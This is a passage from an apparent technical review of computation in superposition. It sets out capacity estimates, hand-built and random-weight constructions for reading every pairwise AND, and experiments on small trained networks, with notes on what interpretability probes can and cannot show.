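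Without noise suppression, the typical error grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, which is the only case in which they need to share neurons. With D = 1,000, d = 10 and T = 1,000, the factor is about 3.2, so an error grows more than 300-fold over five layers.

Bushnaq suggested the new embedding that solved the problem. An August 2025 correction at the top of *Circuits in Superposition* states that some of the mathematics was wrong but that the main conclusions hardly changed. That seems right, because the corrected network still fits a number of circuits proportional to its number of weights, although the dependence on z is worse than in the first version if every circuit must work on every input.

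### How many circuits fit

For an average circuit to work, the propagation error zTd²/D² must be well below 1, the size of the signal. This allows up to about D²/(zd²) circuits.

It is a stricter requirement that every active circuit work on every input. T circuits can form about T^z different sets of z active ones, so there are very many chances for an unusually large error. Linsefors and Bushnaq treat these errors as independent draws from a normal distribution, which is plausible when many small contributions add up, though they don't prove it. The largest of M such draws is typically √(2 ln M) standard deviations from the mean. Here ln M is about z ln T, so the condition tightens to

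z² ln(T) × Td²/D² ≪ 1, or T ≲ D²/(z²d²) up to logarithmic factors.

Average and worst-case errors can differ greatly. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that a layer computing very many logical operations can have an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs, because with enough operations, at least one is nearly always wrong.

With D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 1, the large network has 1,000,000 weights per layer. If each circuit had ten neurons to itself, 100 circuits would fit. The formula gives 1,000²/10² = 10,000 circuits, a hundred times as many. Each circuit has 100 weights per layer, so together they have 1,000,000, exactly as many as the large network. The noise calculation therefore gives the same limit, Tn ≤ N, as the bit argument does for weights of equal precision. At this limit, the large network still has 100 weights per layer for every circuit.

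Even 10,000 circuits is an optimistic figure, because the propagation error is then as large as the signal. A working network must hold far fewer. Including the factor ln T reduces the number to about 1,400, and the sharing rule separately limits it to 4,950. The gain also shrinks quickly when more circuits are active. The formula allows 400 circuits if z = 5 but only 100 if z = 10, which is no better than giving each circuit its own neurons.

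Linsefors and Bushnaq use a noise estimate from *Some costs of superposition* to put the limit at about (1/d) × e^(D/(8zd)) circuits if the network only has to store the circuits' values. For d = 10 and z = 1, the formulas give these numbers.

| Width D | Weights per layer | Circuits with their own neurons | Circuits computed in superposition | Circuits whose values fit in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
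| 1,000 | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 | 27,000 |
| 2,000 | 4 million | 200 | 40,000 | 7 billion |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1,000 | 1 million | about 10⁵³ |

At a width of 1,000 the two kinds of superposition differ little in capacity, but at 2,000 the capacity for storage is more than 100,000 times greater. The exact figures for storage aren't reliable, because the 8 in the exponent comes from a worst-case bound. Commenters on *some costs of superposition* objected to its use as a typical value. For 100 features in 100 dimensions, the estimate would allow only two to be active at once, but all 100 can be, because there is room for 100 directions at right angles. The author accepted that the mathematics was rough but stood by the qualitative conclusions. The theorem by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng gives stronger support for the exponential growth itself.

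### A test with rotations

All these formulas describe very wide networks and ignore constant factors. To see what happens at a realistic size, Linsefors and Bushnaq (December 2025) set a network's weights by hand. Each of their circuits has its own randomly chosen angle and rotates a two-dimensional vector by that angle in every layer.

A plain rotation wouldn't work, because it turns a small amount of noise into an equal amount of noise, and the construction needs inactive circuits to ignore it. So they gave each circuit an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. The circuit rotates its vector only if α is 1, and otherwise outputs zero. In each layer, α also passes through a step function made from two ReLUs,

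ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

which is exactly 0 when α is below 0.25 and exactly 1 when α is above 0.75. Small errors in α therefore disappear. A single ReLU(2α − 1) would also turn 0 into 0 and 1 into 1, but for an active circuit it would double any error in every layer. With two neurons for the vector and two for the indicator, the circuits have a width of d = 4.

The test showed that one of the assumptions was wrong. The circuits' weights were correlated, because every circuit handles its indicator in the same way. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's deviation from that average. They embedded the deviations as before, but used a separate matrix for the average. They gave this matrix some negative entries and balanced them so that the interference between circuits cancels on average.

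The main test used D = 1,000, S = 6 and T = 557 circuits. This was the most the allocation method could fit, and about 2.2 times the 250 that would fit without sharing. The error is the distance between a rotated vector and its correct position. The correct vectors have length 1, so a circuit with an error of 1 or more does no better than one that always outputs zero. The table shows how many of the five rotations had an error below 1.

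| Active circuits (z) | On average over circuits | For every circuit on every input tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The results for one active circuit (z = 1) cover all 557 possible inputs. The results for two and three active circuits each cover 55,700 random combinations, so the true worst cases there may be slightly worse.

The method works for only a few layers. For z = 1, Linsefors and Bushnaq's refined error formula predicts a mean squared error of only about 0.03 after five layers, but by then the measured error had reached the level of guessing. The predictions were good while errors were small. Beyond a certain point, the noise turned on neurons that should have been off, and these let through more noise, which turned on still more neurons. They call this a "seizure", and it begins in the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

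A rough calculation shows why this happens so early. In the test, each large neuron serves about 13 circuits. When one circuit is active, on average nearly two of those 13 share a neuron with it in the previous layer, and their indicators are 1/6 instead of 0. The weights double this, so each such circuit adds about 1/3 to the neuron's weighted sum. The balancing matrix removes the average of this noise but leaves random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.4. An indicator neuron's bias cancels noise only up to 0.5, so close to a tenth of the indicator neurons that should be off turn on. The error formula omits this effect because it assumes that no such neuron turns on.

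More thorough error correction might help. The designer could add extra layers that only remove noise, but these work only for values from a fixed list, such as 0 and 1. A rotated vector can point in any direction, so the designer would first have to restrict the permitted angles. Linsefors and Bushnaq also tried computing the indicators only once and copying them from layer to layer. This reduced the average error somewhat, but the results were broadly similar.

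### When sharing neurons pays off

In a later discussion of the experiment, one of the two wrote that the framework does work when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004, but that this leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

With D = 1,000 and d = 4, (d/D)² is 0.000016, so the condition allows 250 circuits. The same number fits if each circuit has four neurons to itself. The network with 557 circuits had a value of about 0.009, more than twice the threshold, which is consistent with its failure after a few layers.

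For the earlier example with D = 1,000 and d = 10, the condition allows only 40 circuits, whereas the asymptotic formula gave 10,000. Giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 100, so at this size, sharing neurons by this method fits fewer circuits than not sharing them.

The condition allows 0.004 × (D/d)² circuits, and separate neurons allow D/d. Sharing neurons therefore fits more circuits only if D/d exceeds 1/0.004 = 250. For circuits of width 10, the network must be more than 2,500 neurons wide. At a width of 25,000, sharing would fit 25,000 circuits instead of 2,500.

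The same condition also keeps the method far from the limit of one large-network weight per circuit weight. If Td² is at most 0.004 D², then however wide the large network is, it needs at least 250 weights per circuit weight. With d = 10, each circuit needs at least 25,000 of the large network's weights per layer.

The threshold of 0.004 comes from one type of circuit with six copies of each neuron, so other circuits or a better allocation of neurons would probably change it. If only one circuit is ever active, a different design in *block structured computation in superposition* fits D²/d² circuits without error in a network only slightly larger than D. That design still has at least d² weights per layer for each circuit.

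## Computing every pairwise AND: more readable functions than parameters

Packing small circuits into a large network by these methods takes many weights per circuit. The layer by Hänni and colleagues, in contrast, seems to perform many operations per weight. It receives m on/off inputs, only a few of which are on at once, and makes the AND of every pair readable. The number of ANDs grows as m²/2, while the number of weights grows only slightly faster than m.

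Here, a function is "readable" if some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, plus a constant, is within a small error ε of the function's value on every permitted input. If ε is below one half, comparing the sum with one half gives the exact answer.

### Reading the AND of one pair

Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. After the ReLU, its output is one less than the number of its inputs that are on, or 0 if none are on. A neuron therefore responds only if at least two of its inputs are on, but one can't tell from its output which ones. To read the AND of x₁ and x₂, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both.

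Suppose four neurons receive both x₁ and x₂. Neuron a₁ receives nothing else, a₂ also receives x₃, a₃ also receives x₅, and a₄ also receives x₄ and x₅.

| Inputs that are on | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | Average | Correct AND of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₄, x₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
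| x₁, x₅ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

The errors come from neurons that receive inputs besides x₁ and x₂. These errors always push the average up, so the readout never falls below 1 when the AND is true. The same neurons also contribute to the readouts of other pairs. For example, a₄ receives four inputs, so it contributes to the readouts of six pairs.

Four neurons are too few, because a single other input, such as x₅, can reach half of them by chance. Averaging over more neurons makes the errors smaller and more predictable. If each input goes to each neuron with probability p, about a fraction p of the neurons that receive x₁ and x₂ also receive x₃. The average is then about p when only x₁ and x₃ are on, and about p² when only x₃ and x₄ are on. A small p keeps these errors low, but only about p²D of the layer's D neurons receive any given pair,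 so the layer must be wide enough to give every pair many neurons. Hänni and colleagues set p to log² m/√D, which gives each pair about log⁴ m neurons.

### When the ANDs outnumber the weights

For a fixed number of active inputs, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width proportional to log⁸ m/ε² is enough to compute every pairwise AND of m inputs. Using one neuron per AND would take about m²/2 neurons. Each neuron has up to m weights, so for a fixed ε the layer has on the order of m log⁸ m weights. As m grows, this eventually falls below the number of ANDs, because log⁸ m grows more slowly than m.

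If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore all constants in this formula, the ANDs outnumber the weights only once m reaches about 2⁴⁵, or 35 trillion inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ m is already about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the theorem needs more exact analysis before it can give a practical estimate.

A direct calculation gives a much earlier crossover for the simplest case, in which at most two inputs are on and the average only has to be on the correct side of one half. The readout for a pair can fail only if at least half of its neurons also receive the same third input. With p = 0.24, the probability of this for a given pair and third input is below e^(−0.0084D). With 10,000 inputs, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ combinations of a pair and a third input. At a width of D = 3,300, the expected number of failures is below one half, so more than half of all random layers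 have none.

Such a layer has 33 million weights and makes 49,995,000 ANDs readable. Each weight is 0 or 1, so the ANDs also outnumber the bits in the weights. By the same calculation, the ANDs start to outnumber the weights at about 6,000 inputs. A layer needs more neurons if more inputs can be on at once or if the readings must be more accurate, but readable ANDs can outnumber weights with far fewer than trillions of inputs.

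### Inputs that are already in superposition

In a deep network, the previous layer may output the m features in superposition. If both layers have width D, the new layer has only D² weights.

The August 2024 text of the paper gives two different widths for this case. Ignoring logarithmic factors, D must grow as m^(2/3) according to the abstract and a figure caption, but as √m according to the theorem and its formal version in the appendix. Shi and colleagues use √m in their comparison of published results. At that width, the layer has about m weights for its m²/2 ANDs.

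Another result in the paper makes the difference between the two exponents less important, because it allows m to be any fixed power of D, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√D. For example, a layer with D² weights could receive D³ features and make about D⁶/2 ANDs readable. This works because a random weight matrix applied to random feature directions behaves much like random weights applied to the features themselves. However, the D² weights don't include the m feature directions, each with D numbers, which some earlier part of the network has to produce.

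### Random weights are enough

None of this breaks the bit limit, because "the AND of every pair" is one fixed function, so the weights don't have to encode any choices. The weights can even be random, which means a short program with a random seed could reproduce the whole layer. Hänni and colleagues prove that if every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution and all biases are zero, a width of about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, almost always makes every pairwise AND readable.

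The readout for x₁ and x₂ adds the outputs of neurons whose random weights on x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only x₁ and x₂ are on, neurons with same-sign weights output about 0.80 on average and neurons with opposite-sign weights about 0.33, so the difference is positive. If x₂ is off, its weight has no effect on a neuron's output, so both groups have the same average output and the difference is close to zero.

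The same approach works for ANDs of more than two inputs. With a bias of −2 instead of −1, a neuron in the first construction responds only when at least three of its inputs are on. Weighted sums of ANDs give other functions. The OR of two inputs is x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ AND x₂), and their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is on, is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). Hänni and colleagues use this to show that a single layer can make the outputs of any shallow logical circuit readable, although the required width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. The readout weights determine which of these functions is read.

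### The weights that use the ANDs

In the example with 10,000 inputs, the readout for one AND averages about 190 of the 3,300 neurons. A matrix of the readouts for all the ANDs would have 165 billion entries, about 5,000 times the number of weights in the layer. These entries contain no new information, because they follow from the layer's connections by a simple rule.

This changes when different ANDs must have different effects. Suppose a designer can send each AND to any one of 256 destinations in the rest of the network. Specifying each destination takes eight bits, or 400 million bits in total. If the first layer stays fixed, the later weights have to hold these bits, which takes at least 50 million 8-bit weights, or one per AND. With only two possible destinations, each AND needs one bit and the minimum is about 6.2 million weights. The same limit applies to any other independently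 chosen operations.

A single neuron in the next layer has 3,300 weights, which hold 26,400 bits at eight bits each. Specifying a subset of the 50 million ANDs can take 50 million bits, so the neuron can't respond to an arbitrary subset. Specifying one AND takes only about 26 bits, so the neuron could respond to any one of them or to a handful. The small errors in reading each AND also add up as the neuron responds to more of them.

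### Exponentially many features in one vector

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find capacities that grow exponentially with width. In their model, also called *The Ball and the Box*, a vector of D numbers stores m features along random directions, and k randomly chosen features are active. A separate threshold unit for each pair adds the readings of the two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a cutoff. Without interference, the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious cutoff is 1.5.

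The required width D depends on what counts as success. Li and colleagues derive the following widths for the case where only a tiny fraction of the features are active.

| Requirement | Width with a cutoff of 1.5 | Width with the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| The fraction of wrong outputs tends to zero | much larger than k | much larger than k |
| All outputs are right on almost every input | 8k ln m | 2k ln m |
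| The expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero | 16k ln m | 4k ln m |
| All outputs are right on every input | of order k² ln m | not given |

The best cutoff is above 1.5. Absent features far outnumber active ones, so their highest readings are more extreme, and the cutoff has to be higher to exclude them.

A network can be right on almost every input and still have a huge expected number of errors, because errors occur together. If the reading of one active feature is unusually high, many of the ANDs that include it fail at once. In one extreme simulation, every output was correct on all 4,096 random inputs, although the expected number of wrong outputs was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The last row of the table is much stricter because it includes inputs whose active features all disturb the same pair in the same direction.

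Solving the second row for m shows that, with the best cutoff, the vector can store up to about e^(D/2k) features, provided D is much larger than k ln k. A cutoff of 1.5 reduces this to its fourth root, e^(D/8k). ORs are harder than ANDs because an OR has to stay off when both of its features are absent, and both readings may then be among the highest of an enormous number of absent features. Even with the best cutoff, ORs allow only about e^(D/18k) features, the ninth root of the limit for ANDs.

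In another simulation, with 1,024 active features out of 1.1 trillion, a width of 369,072 was enough to get all 6 × 10²³ ANDs right on 97% of inputs.

These results count only the width of the stored vector, not the weights of the threshold units that compute the ANDs. A network built this way would need a separate unit for each AND, each with D weights, so it would have far more weights than functions. The results are better seen as an extension of the exponential storage results. They show that a narrow vector can store features so that one further unit can compute any given AND.

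Even the width in the table isn't a hard limit, because it assumes that features lie along random directions. Li and colleagues also describe a code that needs only 2k numbers, however many features there are. If features 3 and 5 are active, for example, the code consists of the coefficients of the polynomial

(y − 3)²(y − 5)² = y⁴ − 16y³ + 94y² − 240y + 225.

The first coefficient is always 1, so four numbers are enough. To test a pair, a threshold unit evaluates the polynomial at the numbers of the two features and adds the results. The sum is 0 if both features are active and at least 1 otherwise. For features 3 and 4, for instance, it is 0 + 1 = 1. A single unit can compute this sum because it is a weighted sum of the coefficients. However, the method needs high precision. With a million features, the last coefficient can reach about 10²⁴, which takes 80 bits to write down.

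### Circuits with many stages

The advantage disappears when a network must compute a chosen list of ANDs and use the results in further steps. Hänni and colleagues consider logical circuits built in stages, where each gate combines two chosen values from the previous stage and only a few values may be on at any stage. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width D can run such circuits with up to about D^1.5 gates per stage and a very large number of stages, using two layers for each stage. The result covers all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs, but Shi and colleagues note that the published argument is only a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

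The second layer in each stage corrects errors. As *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* explains, no linear readout can recover every feature exactly when m features share D < m dimensions. The readout of one feature picks up some of the others, and the square of this cross-talk averages at least (m − D)/(D(m − 1)). For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, the typical cross-talk from one active feature is at least about 0.01. This error is tolerable in a single readout but could grow over many stages.

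The correction layer works as follows when only a few features are active:

1. Give each feature a random set of about √D neurons, with a random plus or minus sign for each neuron.
2. Read each feature and add the result to its neurons, with those signs.
3. Round each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

Pairs of ReLUs round the totals, much like the step function that removed noise from the on-indicators in the test with rotations. This rounding exactly corrects any total that is off by less than one third. Some errors remain where two active features share a neuron, but averaging over each feature's whole set of neurons makes them small.

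The rounding step explains the limit of D^1.5. With D = 10,000, each feature has about 100 neurons, so with a million features, each neuron serves about 10,000 of them. Errors of 0.01 with random signs then add up to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which is too much to round away. More generally, with m features the total error is about √m/D^0.75, which is small only if m is well below D^1.5. At this width D^1.5 is one million, so each stage of a working network must have fewer gates than that.

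Hänni and colleagues cite further weak evidence that real models correct errors. In a 2023 experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small had very little effect on its output.

Adler and Shavit's network applies a cutoff and passes on exact zeros and ones, and its capacity grows almost as fast as D². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* contrasts this with the D^1.5 gates possible when stages pass on approximate values. A cutoff can recover exactly which features are on, even though a linear readout can't recover their values exactly.

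The exponents alone don't show which method fits more ANDs into a real network. At D = 10,000, Adler and Shavit's formula gives about 300,000 ANDs, including its logarithmic factor but ignoring constants. The correction method's formula gives a million, but without its logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's basic network also allows only two active inputs and becomes much larger if there are more, while the correction method allows a moderate number but fails on a small fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues warn against ranking these results by width alone.

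Both methods compute far fewer gates or ANDs than there are weights. A layer of width 10,000 has 100 million weights, at least 100 for each gate or AND.

### A readable AND may go unused

Researchers often test whether a network represents a concept by training a linear readout, called a probe, on its activations. A successful probe for an AND of two concepts is weak evidence that the network uses the AND, because even a layer with random connections makes ANDs readable. In the example with 10,000 inputs, such a layer makes all 50 million ANDs readable, although no later computation depends on any of them.

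Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks found in 2024 that probes could read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. It would be strange for a model to have a use for so many arbitrary combinations. But if it represents two concepts and their AND happens to be readable, their XOR is readable too. Hänni and colleagues therefore doubt that a model must be using a concept just because a single direction explains, say, 80% of its variance. They also doubt that a model must be using the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a dictionary of directions from a model's activations.

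If a probe does equally well on a trained network and an untrained one of the same shape, its success doesn't show that training produced the AND. A probe may also fail even if the AND is present. The theorem guarantees that a readout exists, but the proof constructs it from the weights, and Shi and colleagues point out that a probe might not be able to learn it from a limited number of examples.

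To find out whether a network uses an AND, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see how its later computation responds. Superposition makes this difficult too. In the example, adding 1 to every neuron that receives both x₁ and x₂ raises the reading of their AND by 1, but also raises the reading for x₁ and x₃ by about 0.24 and the reading for an unrelated pair by about 0.06. If the output changes, any of these other readings could be the cause, so researchers also need to trace which later weights pass the change on.

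## Small trained networks that compute more functions than they have neurons

In every construction so far, a designer set the weights by hand or drew them at random. Training might never produce anything similar. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks can, in limited cases, learn to compute absolute values in superposition. Later experiments have tried to find clearer examples in networks small enough to inspect every weight.

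### One hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

Most of the argument began with a network that Braun and colleagues built to test their method of splitting weights into components. The network has 100 inputs but only 50 neurons. Each input is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network must output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The neurons read from and write to a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, in which every input has a fixed random direction. The stream also carries the inputs straight to the output, so the neurons only have to compute the ReLUs.

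Without any sharing, the network could compute 50 of the ReLUs with one neuron each and leave out the other 50. An omitted ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this baseline. Braun and colleagues cautiously called this "compressed computation", although it looked like computation in superposition, because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should.

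The suspicion was justified. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly at right angles, and two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. A little of every active input therefore leaks into every other output, and the neurons can lower the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by cancelling some of the leak. In effect, their target is

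yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the matrix M contains the leaks with their signs reversed.

Bhagat and colleagues trained an equivalent network directly on this target, which let them vary M. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A random M unrelated to a residual stream restored the advantage, which grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03. When they removed M from a trained network and kept training, the loss immediately returned to the baseline.

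The extra term M makes the task easier by making some parts of the target stronger than others. Suppose that one positive input is active at a time. The network's responses to the 100 inputs form a 100 × 100 matrix. Because they all pass through 50 neurons, the matrix can cover at most 50 independent directions. Without M, the target is equally strong in all 100 directions, so the network misses half of it whichever 50 it covers. With M, some directions are stronger, and the network can cover the strongest 50. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in these directions. For a symmetric random M, a rough calculation gives the lowest loss when the entries are about 0.03, close to where the measured improvement stopped.

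They did not work out the whole mechanism. A network they built from M alone beat the baseline but not the trained network, which is one reason for the "probably" in the title.

### Why the exponent of the loss matters

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons and no residual stream to output ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs, with two inputs active on average. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the functions and ignored the rest, so removing the residual stream was not enough to make it compute more functions than it had neurons. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of what a network that computes only half of them would have.

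A short calculation shows why. Suppose that one input is active with value 1, and that the network treats all inputs alike. One output should be 1 and the other 99 should be 0. The cross-talk bound in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* implies that if the correct output is 1, the squares of the 99 wrong ones add up to at least 1 on average. At best, then, each wrong output is about 0.1. The network can reduce this interference by scaling all of its outputs down by a factor c, which leaves a total error of

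- (1 − c)² + c² with squared error
- (1 − c)⁴ + c⁴/99 with fourth-power error.

The squared error is lowest at c = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Ignoring half of the inputs also gives an average squared error of 1/2, since the error is 1 for an ignored input and 0 for the others. Sharing neurons therefore at best matches ignoring half of the inputs, and it does worse once several inputs are active, because a negative input can cancel a positive one on a shared neuron.

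The fourth-power error falls to about 0.006 at c = 0.82, while ignoring half of the inputs still gives an error of 1/2. Even 99 errors of 0.08 add up to almost nothing when each is raised to the fourth power, but a missing output of 1 counts in full. The trained network's outputs were about 0.81 times their correct size. The match with 0.82 may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes one active input and an ideal arrangement of the interference.

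Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, and each spread the error evenly over the features, as the fourth power did. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports the same contrast between squared and fourth-power error in a separate set of 400 small networks, with widths of up to 400. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum possible cross-talk, even with the best linear readout, while those trained on fourth-power error came within 0.02% of the minimum. Language models are trained on neither loss, so it's unclear which result is the better guide to them.

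### A code made of neurons

In the network trained with fourth-power error, each input has large weights (about 0.34) to five, six or seven neurons and weights of about −0.02 to the others. Each neuron has large weights from 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so they read each feature from the same neurons that received it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by taking the values that one feature produced on its neurons and moving them to the neurons of another feature with the same number of neurons. For every such pair, the second feature's output was then the strongest. So the set of neurons identifies the feature, and the neurons' exact values matter much less.

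Which neurons belong to which feature hardly matters either, as long as the sets overlap little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks by hand that gave every feature five neurons and had only three adjustable numbers: one input weight for the chosen neurons, another for the rest, and a scale for the outputs. The best of these networks had a loss only 12% above the trained network's. When the sets were random and nothing limited their overlaps, the loss was 90% higher. The structure resembles the random sparse wiring that Hänni and colleagues proposed for computing every pairwise AND. Some details remain unexplained, such as why the large input weights vary so much.

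This is good evidence that training can produce a network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. However, the network has two 50 × 100 weight matrices, or 10,000 weights for 100 functions. A network with 100 neurons could give each function its own neuron and would need only 200 nonzero weights, one into and one out of each neuron. Sharing neurons halves the number needed here but requires many more nonzero weights. The 100 functions are also the same function applied to 100 different inputs, which is why three numbers and a regular code can specify nearly all of the network's behaviour.

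In *neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026), Gibson found a similar code on a different task. A small ReLU network receives a mixture of a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width, and must give those tokens equal probability and all others none. Training assigned each token a seemingly random set of neurons. The network in effect switches on every neuron that belongs to any of the tokens present, then lists the tokens whose neurons are all on. It occasionally lists an absent token because the tokens present happen to switch on all of that token's neurons. Gibson can only partly explain the weights, and notes that a toy network is not direct evidence about larger models.

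### Channels for chosen ANDs

ReLUs of single inputs are among the simplest functions a network can compute. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied ANDs to find out whether training produces anything like the shared channels in Adler and Shavit's construction. In their first example, 16 on/off inputs form eight random pairs, and the network must detect whether at least one pair has both inputs on. The network has 16 hidden neurons and one output neuron. It was trained on 30,000 random examples, each with two to six inputs on.

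Sorting the weights by sign reveals the channels. On neurons with a positive output weight, the two inputs of a pair have almost identical weights. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights to the same six neurons, which form the channel for their AND. A negative bias on these neurons largely cancels the signal from a single input. On neurons with a negative output weight, the two inputs of a pair tend to have weights of opposite sign, so the neuron responds when one input is on without its partner, and this counts as evidence against an AND. x₃ and x₄ belong to different pairs but share two channel neurons, which creates a false signal that one of the neurons with a negative output weight offsets.

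Adler and colleagues recovered the pairs from the weights alone by matching each input with the other input whose weights had the most similar sizes. This method found nearly all of the pairs if the network had seen enough data to learn its task well.

But this network computes only eight ANDs with 16 neurons, so each AND could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping channels because many more solutions have overlapping channels than separate ones. A network can therefore have neurons that respond to several unrelated things even when it isn't short of neurons.

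To look for a limit, Adler and colleagues switched to ANDs of four inputs, chosen at random from 32. They trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons on up to 64 ANDs. At all three sizes, errors began when there were about as many ANDs as neurons. They acknowledge that this is not really superposition.

The weights suggest a reason for this limit. An AND seems to need about two neurons that have positive weights on all four of its inputs. In a network with 32 neurons, roughly half have positive output weights, and about half of the input weights on those neurons are positive. That leaves about 32 × 32/4 = 256 positive input weights. Each use of a neuron for an AND takes four of them, so there are enough for 64 uses, or two for each of 32 ANDs. ANDs of two inputs overlap more, and Adler and colleagues found that networks could learn many more of those.

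In these networks, all the ANDs feed a single yes-or-no answer. Adler and colleagues also trained networks with several outputs, each with its own eight four-input ANDs, on the same 32 neurons. With two outputs, both were right on 97.3% of test inputs, and with three outputs, all were right on 95.1%. With four outputs, which again means 32 ANDs for 32 neurons, the error rate rose to about a third.

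The number of bits in the weights did not limit these networks. Specifying 32 four-input ANDs of 32 inputs takes about 367 bits, and the single-output network with 32 neurons has 1,089 parameters. Errors therefore began at about a third of a bit per parameter, far less than even an 8-bit weight can hold.

### A dense circuit for every AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs at once. In the main experiment, exactly three of 100 inputs were on, and a trained linear readout had to recover all 4,950 pairwise ANDs from 1,000 neurons. Most pairs had neither input on, so the loss gave more weight to the rarer cases, making the three cases (neither, one or both inputs on) count equally.

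Training found a dense solution rather than the sparse one that Hänni and colleagues had used for their main proof. Every neuron received a substantial weight from every input. Nearly every weight had one of two values, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest, and the two values were arranged in no apparent pattern.

We can read the AND of x₁ and x₂ by sorting the neurons into four groups according to the signs of their weights on these two inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, the groups give these outputs.

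| x₁ | x₂ | A: both positive | B: only x₁ positive | C: only x₂ positive | D: both negative | 4(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout averages over all the neurons in each group to reduce the noise from the third active input, so all 1,000 neurons contribute to every AND. According to Newgas's approximate analysis, this gives a smaller error than sparse wiring when few inputs are on, because the average includes many more neurons. The training also penalised large weights, which favours spreading each computation over many small weights.

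The design was the same at almost every width Newgas tried, from 20 neurons to 10,000. Above 4,950 neurons, each AND could have had its own neuron, but the network still spread every AND over all of them. Sparsity affected the design more than width did. With ten or more inputs on, and especially with few neurons, some networks output roughly 0.4(xᵢ + xⱼ) for each pair instead of computing the AND.

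It is debatable how much of this the first layer learned. When Newgas froze the first layer's weights at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor. This fits the earlier result that random weights are enough to make every AND readable.

The experiment also had plenty of weights by design. The readout has an entry for each ordered pair of inputs, so it has 1,000 × 10,000, or ten million, weights, about 2,000 for each AND. Newgas treats the readout as a stand-in for later layers that would use many of the ANDs.

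Newgas found a dense circuit, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a sparse code. The two experiments differ in task, loss and penalty on large weights, and any of these could account for the difference. The results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict whether sharing in a real model will be dense or sparse.

### Two neurons for any number of names

A network can manage with few neurons without using superposition. Suppose it must recognise the names of famous people, and each first name and each last name belongs to only one of them. A designer can give every first name a different score and the matching last name the opposite score. For example, "Babe" could get +1 and "Ruth" −1, and "Peyton" +2 and "Manning" −2. Two neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the two scores. For "Babe Ruth" the sum is 0, so both neurons stay off. For "Peyton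 Ruth" it is 1, so one neuron turns on and the network rejects the name.

These two neurons can memorise any number of names, at least with unlimited precision. But a list of n people has 2n first and last names, each with a weight to both neurons, so the network has 4n input weights. The second neuron's weights are the first's with the signs reversed, which still leaves 2n weights to set.

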